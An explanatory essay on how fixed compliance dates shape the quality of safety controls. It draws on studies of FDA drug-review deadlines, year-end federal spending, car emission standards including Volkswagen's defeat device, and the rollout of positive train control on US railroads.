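# Regulatory deadlines and the quality of AI safety tools: what fixed compliance dates get built

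## How a compliance date creates a market, and how to judge what it sells

Laws on company accounts, health records, privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) usually set a compliance date, the day from which a legal duty applies and a regulator can penalise a firm for not meeting it. The date often falls after the rule takes effect, so that firms can prepare. For new US health-data standards, the default gap is at most 180 days, according to *Compliance dates for implementation of new or modified standards and implementation specifications* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

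Firms buy tools and services to prepare for a compliance date. Software vendors sell programs that keep records, restrict access or generate reports. Consultants explain the law and draft policies. Third-party auditors check whether the firm complies, and the firm usually chooses and pays them. Certifiers issue a certificate that the firm can show to customers. US-listed financial institutions spent nearly $10 billion on compliance technology in 2019, compared with $2.2 billion on auditing, according to *RegTech* (2022), an Oxford Law Blogs article by the finance scholar Ben Charoenwong and three colleagues.

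Some of this money pays for working controls, which are technical or organisational measures that change how a system behaves or how often harm occurs. It also pays for compliance documents, which are policies, reports, checklists and certificates stating that the firm has met its duty. Whether a deadline makes anyone safer depends a good deal on how the money is split between the two.

### A backup and a backup policy

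A backup policy is a compliance document stating that the firm copies its data every night and naming the person in charge. A tested backup is a working control, because somebody has loaded last night's copy onto a spare machine and confirmed that the records came back. Only the tested backup is of any use after a fire, but the policy takes much less work to produce. The vendor page for D3Rx's *Contingency Plan*, a template for medical practices, advertises two pages of text, including a backup checklist, and gives an estimate of ten minutes to customise them.

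The gap can open without any intent to deceive. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes from the main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the cloud storage meant to hold daily backups was empty. The backup program was older than the database it had to copy, so it stopped with an error on each run, and the mail server rejected the warning emails. GitLab said the day after the accident that its five backup or replication techniques were either unreliable or had never been set up. Staff restored the site from a copy that an engineer had made for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. The company lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab wrote that the backups were not tested regularly because "nobody was responsible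 for testing this procedure".

An inspector who read GitLab's backup procedures in December 2016 would have found them in order, as GitLab evidently did. Only an attempt to restore the data would have exposed the fault. Documents still have some value. GitLab's current backup policy covers monitoring and trial restorations, so it describes a control that staff can check.

Laws differ in how strict they are on this point. The US health-data rule, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), requires organisations to create and maintain retrievable copies of patient data. It marks the backup plan "Required" but periodic testing of the plan "Addressable". An organisation must carry out an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate in the circumstances. Otherwise, the organisation must record why it is not, and adopt an equivalent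 alternative where that is reasonable. A firm may therefore, with written reasons, replace or omit the testing that would show whether its backups work.

### The firm's choice as an inequality

Suppose a firm can meet its date with either a control or a document. If it buys the document, it pays the lower price but runs two risks. An inspector may come, see through the paper and impose a penalty; and the accident that the control would have prevented may happen. The firm saves money by building the control when

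p × d × F + L > C

Here p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance that the inspector can tell a control from a document, and F is the penalty. L is the firm's own loss that the control is expected to prevent, and C is how much more the control costs than the document. All the terms cover the same period, say a year. The logic comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which applied the economics of rational choice to lawbreaking. In its model, people offend when the expected gain exceeds the expected sanction.

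In a hypothetical example, the control costs $480,000 more than the document but saves the firm $100,000 in its own losses, and the penalty is $5 million. The chance of an inspection is 5%, and an inspector can tell the document from the control 20% of the time. The expected penalty for buying the document is 0.05 × 0.20 × $5 million, or $50,000. The control is therefore worth $150,000 to the firm, far less than the extra $480,000, so the firm buys the document. The table varies the two probabilities and holds everything else fixed.

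| Chance of inspection (p) | Chance the inspector can tell (d) | p × d × F + L | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $150,000 | Document |
| 5% | 90% | $325,000 | Document |
| 50% | 20% | $600,000 | Control |
| 50% | 90% | $2,350,000 | Control |

Because p, d and F multiply, a very low value of one can offset high values of the others. At a 5% inspection rate, even an infallible inspector would not change this firm's decision, since pdF would reach only $350,000. No penalty would change it if inspectors could never tell the difference. More skilled inspectors do reduce the number of inspections needed. With d at 20%, the regulator would have to inspect more than 38% of firms to change the decision, while with d at 90%, about 8.5% would be enough.

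Field evidence broadly supports this. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed studies of pollution control and concluded that monitoring and enforcement reduce actual emissions as well as recorded violations. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine raised compliance substantially more than an additional inspection, and that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. One reading is that other firms learn from a fine, but not from an inspection, that the regulator can recognise a violation and will act on it. But pollution is a favourable case, because instruments can measure what leaves a pipe. It is harder for an inspector to tell whether a hospital really restricts access to its records, so d is lower there.

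L may also mislead, because it counts only what the firm would lose. If a hospital leaks its records, much of the damage falls on patients, and that damage enters the hospital's calculation only through lawsuits, lost business or the penalty F. A control can therefore be well worth its price to society even when the document is the cheaper purchase for the firm.

### What a fixed date adds

So far the inequality describes any legal duty. A fixed date changes its terms in three ways, one of which favours controls.

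A compliance date assures vendors of demand. A company that spends $20 million developing a product (another invented figure) must recover $400,000 from each of 50 customers but only $20,000 from each of 1,000. If a law guarantees 1,000 customers, C falls, perhaps below the $150,000 at which the firm in the example would switch. The broker-dealer study published on Oxford Law Blogs shows that firms invested in response to a new duty. In 2014, after the discovery of large Ponzi schemes, US regulators amended a rule to require certain securities firms to state that they maintained internal controls over their capital and their customers' assets. Affected firms raised their IT budgets, bought data-management software and servers, and advertised more jobs that called for compliance skills. Customer complaints against them fell by 3.5%, and the damages customers alleged per employee fell by 29%.

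The comparison is natural and fairly persuasive, since the drop was concentrated in firms that invested more and in the kinds of misconduct that software detects most easily. But the complaints concerned unsuitable advice, excessive trading and commissions, which the rule did not address. The drop was a useful side effect of better data, and it does not show whether fewer firms failed and lost their customers' money. The study also does not separate the effect of the date from that of the duty. Assured demand is just as good for sellers of templates, which cost very little to develop.

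The other two effects follow from simple reasoning, and both work against controls. The first is that a date limits the time available. If a firm needs two years to rebuild the way its systems grant access and the date is one year away, it cannot have the control in time at any price, so it buys the document even where the inequality favours the control. The second is that the pressure to build the control mostly disappears once the date has passed and the firm has a certificate on file, though the firm may still build it.

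A common date also sends every firm to the auditors at once. If 1,000 firms need audits and 40 qualified auditors can each complete ten careful ones before the deadline, only 400 firms can get a careful audit. Either the other 600 miss the date, or the auditors cut the time they spend on each job by more than half. If they cut the time, d falls just when the most firms are deciding what to buy.

### Symbolic adoption

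Sociologists had described the same behaviour without the arithmetic. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations acquire many departments, programmes and procedures that bear little relation to their daily work because these provide legitimacy. An organisation that has the structures courts, funders and the public expect is safer from challenge, whether or not the structures do anything. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Organisations keep such structures separate from their daily work so that the structures don't disrupt it.

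Later writers call this symbolic adoption, meaning that a firm takes on a required practice for appearance while its daily work stays the same. In substantive adoption, the firm builds the practice into its work. Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. They treat the two as ends of a scale and stress that no direct measure of a firm's place on it exists, so their study of US hospitals infers it from patterns of data breaches over time.

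Meyer and Rowan also saw that the gap is wider in some fields than in others. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one more easily than they can discredit a high-school graduate. Efficiency tends to decide which organisations succeed when outsiders can evaluate the output, and appearance counts for more when they cannot. This is a theory of how d in the inequality varies between fields.

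The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the idea to compliance with US civil rights law. Her book *Working Law* (2016) identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes in a summary of her earlier work, the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) argued that intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants enlarge the market for their services when they emphasise or exaggerate a legal threat and then offer the remedy.

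Her most troubling claim is that once most employers have a certain policy or grievance procedure, judges begin to treat its presence as evidence of compliance, as the firms do. If she is right, d can decline as documents spread, because inspectors come to look for the document itself.

The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, in an article on compliance technology that Caroline Bradley reviewed for Jotwell in 2009, argued that programmers also decide what the law means when they translate it into compliance software. They tend to turn broad principles into fixed rules, and they do so out of the regulator's sight. A firm that installs such a program adopts the programmer's reading of the law, perhaps without knowing that other readings are possible.

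### Goods that buyers cannot judge

A firm that sincerely wants a control may still fail to get one. Suppose it hires a company to try to break into its systems and receives a report with few findings. The systems may be sound, or the testers may have hardly looked, and the report would look the same either way. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

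Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested possible remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers posted prices, learned whether a customer needed the cheap or the expensive service, then chose which to provide and which to charge for. The experimenters varied four conditions in all sixteen combinations: whether sellers had to provide a sufficient service (liability), whether they had to charge for the service they provided (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether buyers could choose among several sellers (competition). Liability made a crucial difference. Verifiability, which in theory should have worked as well, had a minor effect at best, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more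 efficient, because sellers often provided an insufficient service.

This result is discouraging for compliance services, since buyers ordinarily rely on reputation and competition. Applying it to them takes some care, because liability in the laboratory made bad service impossible, which no court can do. The experiment's buyers also gained from good quality, whereas a firm that finds it cheaper to buy just the document may know that the audit is superficial and prefer it that way. The seller then fails the patients, investors or job applicants whom the law was supposed to protect, and who are not party to the sale.

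### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be used to judge the results of any compliance date, from those for early car emission limits to those in the EU's AI Act. The Act's date for high-risk systems was moved after suppliers had begun to build for it.

- What did firms have to do by the date? A limit on grams of pollutant leaves less room for paper than a duty to maintain "appropriate" procedures.
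- What did firms and their suppliers build? Sales figures do not answer this, because they add controls and documents together.
- Who checked it, how often, and who paid the checker? The answers give a rough idea of p and d.
- What happened to the harm that lawmakers wanted to reduce?

A count of breaches or accidents is weak evidence for answering the last question. Angst and colleagues point out that security budgets and data breaches rose together for years, which could mean that the spending was useless, that attackers improved faster, or that firms with better monitoring noticed more breaches. The count is even weaker evidence for a single firm. If a firm without a control has a 2% chance of a breach each year, it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

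Certificates, by contrast, are plentiful but are weak evidence that a firm has a control unless the auditor reliably catches firms that lack it. Suppose half of all firms have the control and all of them pass the audit, while the auditor catches 20% of the firms without it. Then only 56% of certificate holders have the control, compared with 50% of all firms. If the auditor catches 90%, the share rises to 91%.

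Better evidence compares firms that faced a duty with similar firms that did not. Randomized experiments provide the strongest evidence. Natural comparisons, such as between firms on either side of a size threshold, are nearly as strong if the two groups were alike beforehand. A single case study can show that a particular tool did little to improve safety, but not how common such tools are.

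## What a fixed date alone does to the quality of work: drug reviews and year-end contracts

When a law imposes a duty and a date together, researchers can rarely tell which of the two changed firms' behaviour. Two bodies of research on the US government come closer to isolating the effect of the date. One covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff must finish reviewing most new drugs within a set number of months. The other covers federal agencies, which buy goods and services all year with money that mostly expires on September 30. In both cases, the kind of work stays roughly the same while the time left before the deadline varies.

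### Drug reviews against the clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies would pay fees that allowed the agency to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would complete nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest (ten since 1997). If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

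Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the effect on safety with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time. They tracked withdrawals for safety reasons, new black-box warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and dosage forms that manufacturers stopped selling. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later had a withdrawal or a black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others.

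The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records also had gaps, and released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The rate near a deadline was thus three times the rate for other drugs, down from nearly five times. These percentages are only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

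A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first used 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to show that the deadlines caused bunching, a pile-up of decisions just before a date. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the rate in the sixth month had been low. When the limit for standard drugs went from twelve months to ten, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

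The evidence on quality comes from 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. The link with discontinued dosage forms was no longer statistically significant. Withdrawals are rare, and the standard error of the withdrawal estimate is compatible with an odds ratio from about 1.5 to 32, so the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

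The drugs themselves might explain the difference, because reviewers may have approved the easy ones early and taken until the deadline on the troublesome ones. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the manufacturer's experience. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law existed, and found a similar pattern. The second comparison addresses this possibility better, because troublesome drugs presumably took longer before 1992 as well.

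Their explanation is that an agency's overseers can see a late decision the next day, and it costs money, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Reviewers with both risks in mind will put the deadline first, and the work most likely to suffer is whatever comes last. In drug review, that means writing the label, with its warnings and instructions for safe use, and consulting outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. It is less clear whether this was especially true of drugs approved at the last minute, since the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

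### The FDA's continuing objection

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the longer study also contained errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, a larger FDA team (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) then studied 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 onwards. Of these, 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received a new boxed warning. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning. But Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, notes that the team could not predict either outcome from how close to its goal date a drug was approved.

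These rebuttals come from employees of the agency whose decisions are in question, which calls for some care, though they also know its records best. A sample with 11 withdrawals could easily miss a real effect, but Carpenter's positive result rests on similarly few events. The two sides also cover different years. The 2017 sample leaves out drugs submitted in the first five years of the deadlines, when reviewers had the least practice working to them. The critics don't dispute the bunching, only its link to safety, which is plausible but unsettled.

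*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference overall in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That is compatible with a deadline effect. If Carpenter's corrected figures were exactly right, the rate of serious problems would be about 8% across all 314 drugs and 5% among those approved away from a deadline, a difference that is hard to detect in a few hundred drugs. The law also paid for more reviewers, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the deadline and the extra funding.

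### Dates that no law set

Dates with no legal force give better evidence on the effect of the date itself. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals from the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the share of an average month, although the researchers found no formal year-end quota at any of these regulators. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. It is difficult to see how a property of the drugs could produce this pattern, which the paper calls "desk-clearing".

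Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. With full controls, the US estimate is only marginally significant, while the European one is firmer. Novelty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Nor did manufacturers seem to be timing risky applications for a busy month, because drugs due for a decision in December, based on their submission dates, had no more adverse effects than others. December drugs did worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month.

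This supports Carpenter's mechanism with a different source of variation, though the measure of harm is rougher. Anyone can report an adverse effect, a report records only a suspicion, and popular drugs collect more reports (Cohen and colleagues could adjust for sales only in the US). Their estimate of deaths has the same problems. They multiply 77 December approvals a year in the US and EU by 1,200 reports per drug, take 20% of the result as excess, and count the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. That gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and up to 9,000 under other assumptions. The calculation counts every reported death as caused by the drug and leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether the rush did more harm than good.

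### The last week of the budget year

Federal purchasing measures more cleanly how strongly a date can concentrate activity. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Liebman and Mahoney found that US agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week before it. That week accounted for 8.7% of the year's spending, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

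The reason is partly prudence. An agency does not know in October what it will need by the following summer, so it holds some money back. If no emergency comes, it reaches September with funds that are about to lapse. Suppose it has $1 million left, and the best project it can spend that on is worth only $600,000 to it. It would wait if it could keep the money and buy something worth $900,000 next year, but since the money lapses on September 30, it buys the $600,000 project. Its standard for an acceptable purchase drops even if nobody on the staff is careless or short of time.

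Liebman and Mahoney tested this using quality ratings from a dataset that covered $130 billion of information technology (IT) projects. In the 2013 working-paper version of their study, year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to score below the middle of the scale. This too is a natural comparison, and the projects that agencies leave until September may differ from the rest in ways that were not recorded. But one federal agency could carry unused IT money into the next year, and its IT spending had neither the September spike nor the drop in quality. That fits the theory, though a single agency may be unusual for other reasons.

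The authors calculated that letting every agency carry money over would raise the value of the spending by up to 13%, a figure that depends on their model of how agencies behave. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, staff who can keep their money may procrastinate, but the authors thought the risk worth taking.

### A firm buying compliance software

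Suppose a hospital must monitor access to patient records by June 1. It buys a program for this in March, and the supplier installs it in April. The remaining work is slower. The hospital has to connect the older departments, decide which kinds of access should trigger an alert, train somebody to read the alerts, and check that a snooping employee would actually set one off. On June 1 anybody can see whether the hospital has the program, but whether the alerts work may not become clear for years. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, an inspector can spot lateness almost every time but poor configuration only occasionally. If the hospital behaves as Carpenter's reviewers appear to have done, it will meet the date and cut the last steps, which are needed to make the program work as a control. Firms also put off work until close to the deadlines in Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley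 Act, on financial controls, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

The purchasing study points to a different problem, which can occur even when there is plenty of time. If the hospital's managers have set aside money for this date alone and will take back whatever is left, the compliance officer has a reason to accept a mediocre product that a buyer who could keep the money would refuse. Letting the officer spend the money on testing after June 1 would help with this. More time would help only with unfinished configuration. The seller may be in a hurry too, since Cohen and colleagues list sales among the activities in which other researchers have found the same surges, and one of the studies they cite concerns business software.

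The analogy is imperfect in several ways. FDA reviewers judge other companies' products and do not pay when a drug injures someone, whereas a hospital bears at least part of the cost of its own breach and so has some reason to finish the work. A legal deadline doesn't normally make a firm's money expire. The FDA's record of meeting its deadlines was public and tied to its income, while a firm that expects few inspections may be late. Firms could also fare worse than the FDA because a shared compliance date creates a rush for auditors. The FDA's time limit for each drug starts when the application arrives, so its deadlines are spread throughout the year.

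More important, both research programmes compare hurried work with unhurried work, not with what would have happened without a date. Without one, the hospital might go another three years with no monitoring, and even a badly configured program that catches a third of the snoopers would be better than that. The studies give reason to expect lower quality from purchases made just before a date, but they don't show whether the date reduces harm on balance.

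Cohen and colleagues propose a way to address the rush in drug approvals while keeping the date. Regulators would place approvals made at the end of the year in a "holding tank" and review them again in January, before the drugs went on sale. For compliance software, the nearest equivalent would be a second inspection, announced in advance and held some months after the date, in which the inspector tries to open a patient's record without permission and waits to see whether anyone notices.

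## Deadlines that produced working equipment: car emission limits and automatic train braking

American carmakers already face a second inspection of roughly this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies each model before sale, and several years later the manufacturer must test a sample of cars that customers have been driving. If they emit too much, the manufacturer must recall and repair the model. The limits go back to a 1970 law that gave the industry less than four years to meet standards that no car could then meet. In 2008 Congress gave railroads seven years to install equipment that brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to. Both industries finished years late, but the two laws are the best evidence that a fixed date can force firms to build a working control.

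Such rules are known as technology forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define this as mandating a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. They argue that how regulators carry out the mandate strongly affects what firms develop.

### Ninety per cent by 1975

A catalytic converter passes exhaust over precious metals, which turn most of the pollution into harmless gases. The inventor Eugene Houdry had a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, but carmakers did not install it. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls. Federal limits at that time followed what was already feasible. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit recalled the health secretary's 1967 complaint that, without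 regulation, the technology had "tended to meander along".

The U.S. Congress' *Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (1970) required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Each car had to meet the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. Manufacturers could not sell a new car without an EPA certificate, and they faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold without one.

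Congress knew the industry might miss the deadline, so it let manufacturers apply for a suspension, limited to one year. The head of the EPA could grant it if four conditions held: the delay was essential to the public interest, the industry had made "all good faith efforts", the applicant had shown that the technology was not available in time, and a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise. He also had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

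### The extension of 1973

Five manufacturers applied for a one-year extension in the spring of 1972. Of the 500 test cars in the evidence, only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, still refused, predicting that the converters would be good enough in time. The manufacturers went to court, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit told him to reconsider. The judges thought a mistaken refusal more dangerous than a mistaken extension, because a year's delay would add little pollution while a refusal could do grave economic damage. The EPA could in theory shut the industry down if no company passed, but the judges were sure it never would, because about one American job in seven depended on cars.

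By then General Motors had three cars that still met the limits after 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus's second ruling, which opens the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), contains a cautious estimate of the share of each company's sales that would pass: 93% at General Motors, 55% at Ford, 26% at American Motors and International Harvester, and none at Chrysler.

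This time Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay, mainly because of the manufacturing risk. The industry would need more than ten million converters, and to be ready it had skipped much of the usual testing of production lines. He gave weight to the testimony of two suppliers of converter parts, who predicted trouble just as the carmakers did, but who stood to lose sales from a delay, while the carmakers had an obvious motive for the prediction.

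His interim limits dealt with the rush by setting a stricter standard for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Cars sold there would need converters, while most models sold elsewhere could pass without them. Every manufacturer would therefore have to mass-produce converters, but in small enough numbers to find and correct its mistakes. Almost all carmakers adopted converters in 1975.

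The short deadline probably influenced which technology carmakers adopted. Honda had an engine that burned fuel cleanly enough to need no converter, and every Honda the EPA tested easily met the 1975 limits. The National Academy of Sciences considered the engine superior. Ruckelshaus accepted this, but calculated that the other manufacturers would need well over five years to retool their factories, whereas they could add a converter to the engines they already made.

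After the one-year extension, manufacturers obtained a second reprieve and by 1975 were seeking a third, according to the Congressional Record. The table combines figures from Ruckelshaus's decision with later limits that Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues list in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, an economic study of half a century of exhaust standards.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
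|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original target for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | about 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limit for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limit for 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit for 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Limit from 1994 (phased in) | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The hydrocarbon target took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide target six years late and the nitrogen oxide target about eighteen years late. Even so, the interim limits for 1975 were 83% below the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions of an uncontrolled car, and roughly half the previous year's limits.

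### What came out of the exhaust

The average new car emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and half a gram in 2020. Jacobsen and colleagues found that emissions of all three pollutants fell by more than 99%. Emissions had been flat before regulation began, and fell mostly in the years when the limits tightened.

California began to limit carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with 1966 models, two years before the federal government, and emissions from Californian cars also fell two years earlier. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which neither government yet limited, rose slightly. The data from these years are sparse, and the estimated effect on hydrocarbons alone is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. But a comparison of cars with light trucks, whose limits tightened by different amounts in the 1990s, uses far more data and also shows a large effect. Overall, Jacobsen and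 colleagues attribute between half and all of the decline to the standards.

Recalls seem to have made manufacturers careful. About 80 million vehicles, or 16% of those sold, were subject to recalls between 1975 and 2008, though some recalls were for minor matters. A company cannot be sure how well a converter will work after 50,000 miles, so it leaves a margin, and new vehicles typically emit about half the limit. The drug and purchasing studies would lead one to expect the opposite from work done against a deadline. The likely reason for the difference is that the manufacturer is still responsible for the product years after the date.

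Delay was still costly. The same economists estimate that phasing in a later set of limits from 2003 instead of 2004 would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion to society. That figure comes from a model of the car market and does not apply directly to the 1970s.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The EPA's test specifies the fuel, the machine the car runs on and the speed at every second for 30 minutes. This makes results comparable between models and over decades, but also makes the test easy for a car's software to recognise.

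Volkswagen exploited this with a defeat device, software that typically switches on parts of the emission controls only when it detects a laboratory test, so the car passes and then pollutes more on the road. The scandal cost the company $22 billion, the largest car settlement in American history. The inspector was measuring the exhaust itself, but d in the first section's inequality (the chance that an inspector can tell a control from a document) had still dropped to almost zero.

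The EPA tests used cars with the same procedure it uses for new ones, so the same cheating software could go undetected both times. Roadside sensors are much harder to fool because they shine a beam through the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic, but they are too inaccurate to judge a single car. Jacobsen and colleagues checked their results against more than 50 million of these roadside readings and concluded that the long decline in emissions is real, so the cheating, though serious, did not undo what the limits had achieved.

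Differences between test cars and the cars sold also predate the software. In 1973 Ruckelshaus gave little weight to some of Ford's fuel figures because the company had traditionally set up its test and certification cars with a significantly different air-fuel mixture from the cars it sold.

### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) uses radio to connect a computer in the locomotive to equipment beside the track and to the dispatcher's office. If the driver does not slow down for a red signal, the system gives a warning and then stops the train. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended PTC since 1969. Railroads had no general duty to install it until after a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

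A month later, Congress required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous materials. The law required the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most railroads expected to miss the deadline. It suggested that Congress allow extensions on particular lines, case by case. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) expected to be one to five years late.

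The reasons were mostly technical. PTC has more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation products, and nobody had designed or tested the existing ones to work together. Smaller railroads struggled to get parts from the few suppliers. American railroads also run trains on one another's track, so each system had to communicate with other companies' locomotives. One large freight railroad had 260 other companies using its track. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, was poorly placed to intervene. Its officials told GAO that the railroads' annual reports lacked the detail to follow each company's progress.

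Efforts in Congress to postpone the deadline stalled in May 2015, when a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia and killed eight people, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). PTC was not yet working on that stretch of track, and the accident investigators said it would have prevented the crash. In October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. According to the Department of Transportation, a railroad could have up to two more years if it met six criteria. It could meet part of this test by running trains under PTC in regular service on at least one section of its network. The FRA also began to require quarterly progress reports.

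The reports showed early which railroads were behind. In 2018 GAO found that 14 commuter railroads planned to start field tests less than a year before the new deadline, although the FRA estimated that these tests take at least a year. Only four of 42 railroads had finished by the end of 2018, and nearly all the others received an extension. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020), 24 railroads were at the same stage in December 2019 as in March. The extension seems to have reduced the pressure on them, as one would expect, though some had expanded their testing to much more of their track. In February 2020 the FRA said eight railroads were at risk of missing the final deadline, which it had no power to extend.

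On December 29, 2020, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it. The agency had certified every system.

It is less certain how many lives this saves. In 2018 the accident investigators said that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents they had examined since the law passed. That figure is based on expert judgement about individual crashes and does not measure how far accident rates fell once the equipment was working. PTC also does not prevent collisions at road crossings or the deaths of trespassers, who make up most of the people killed on American railways.

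### Why these dates produced equipment

Both laws specified a physical result, and the regulators required tests of the product itself. A railroad had to run trains, and a carmaker could get a certificate only by presenting a car, not by writing a good policy on exhaust emissions.

The carmakers' penalties were also large compared with the cost of complying. Ruckelshaus estimated that emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model. With a fine of $10,000 per car, complying would save money if the chance of being inspected and caught exceeded 1.6%, even for a manufacturer that lost nothing from its own pollution. Every model needed a certificate before sale, so the chance of inspection was close to 100%. This argument is weaker for the railroads. In 2015 the FRA mentioned a fine of $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track,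 which was small for companies with revenues in the hundreds of millions, although the agency could also issue emergency orders.

Firms had to produce evidence to get most of these extensions. Congress gave every railroad the three years to 2018, but a railroad had to show what it had built to get the two years after that. By contrast, the EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties and the repeated deferrals for small companies under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave more time even to firms that had done nothing.

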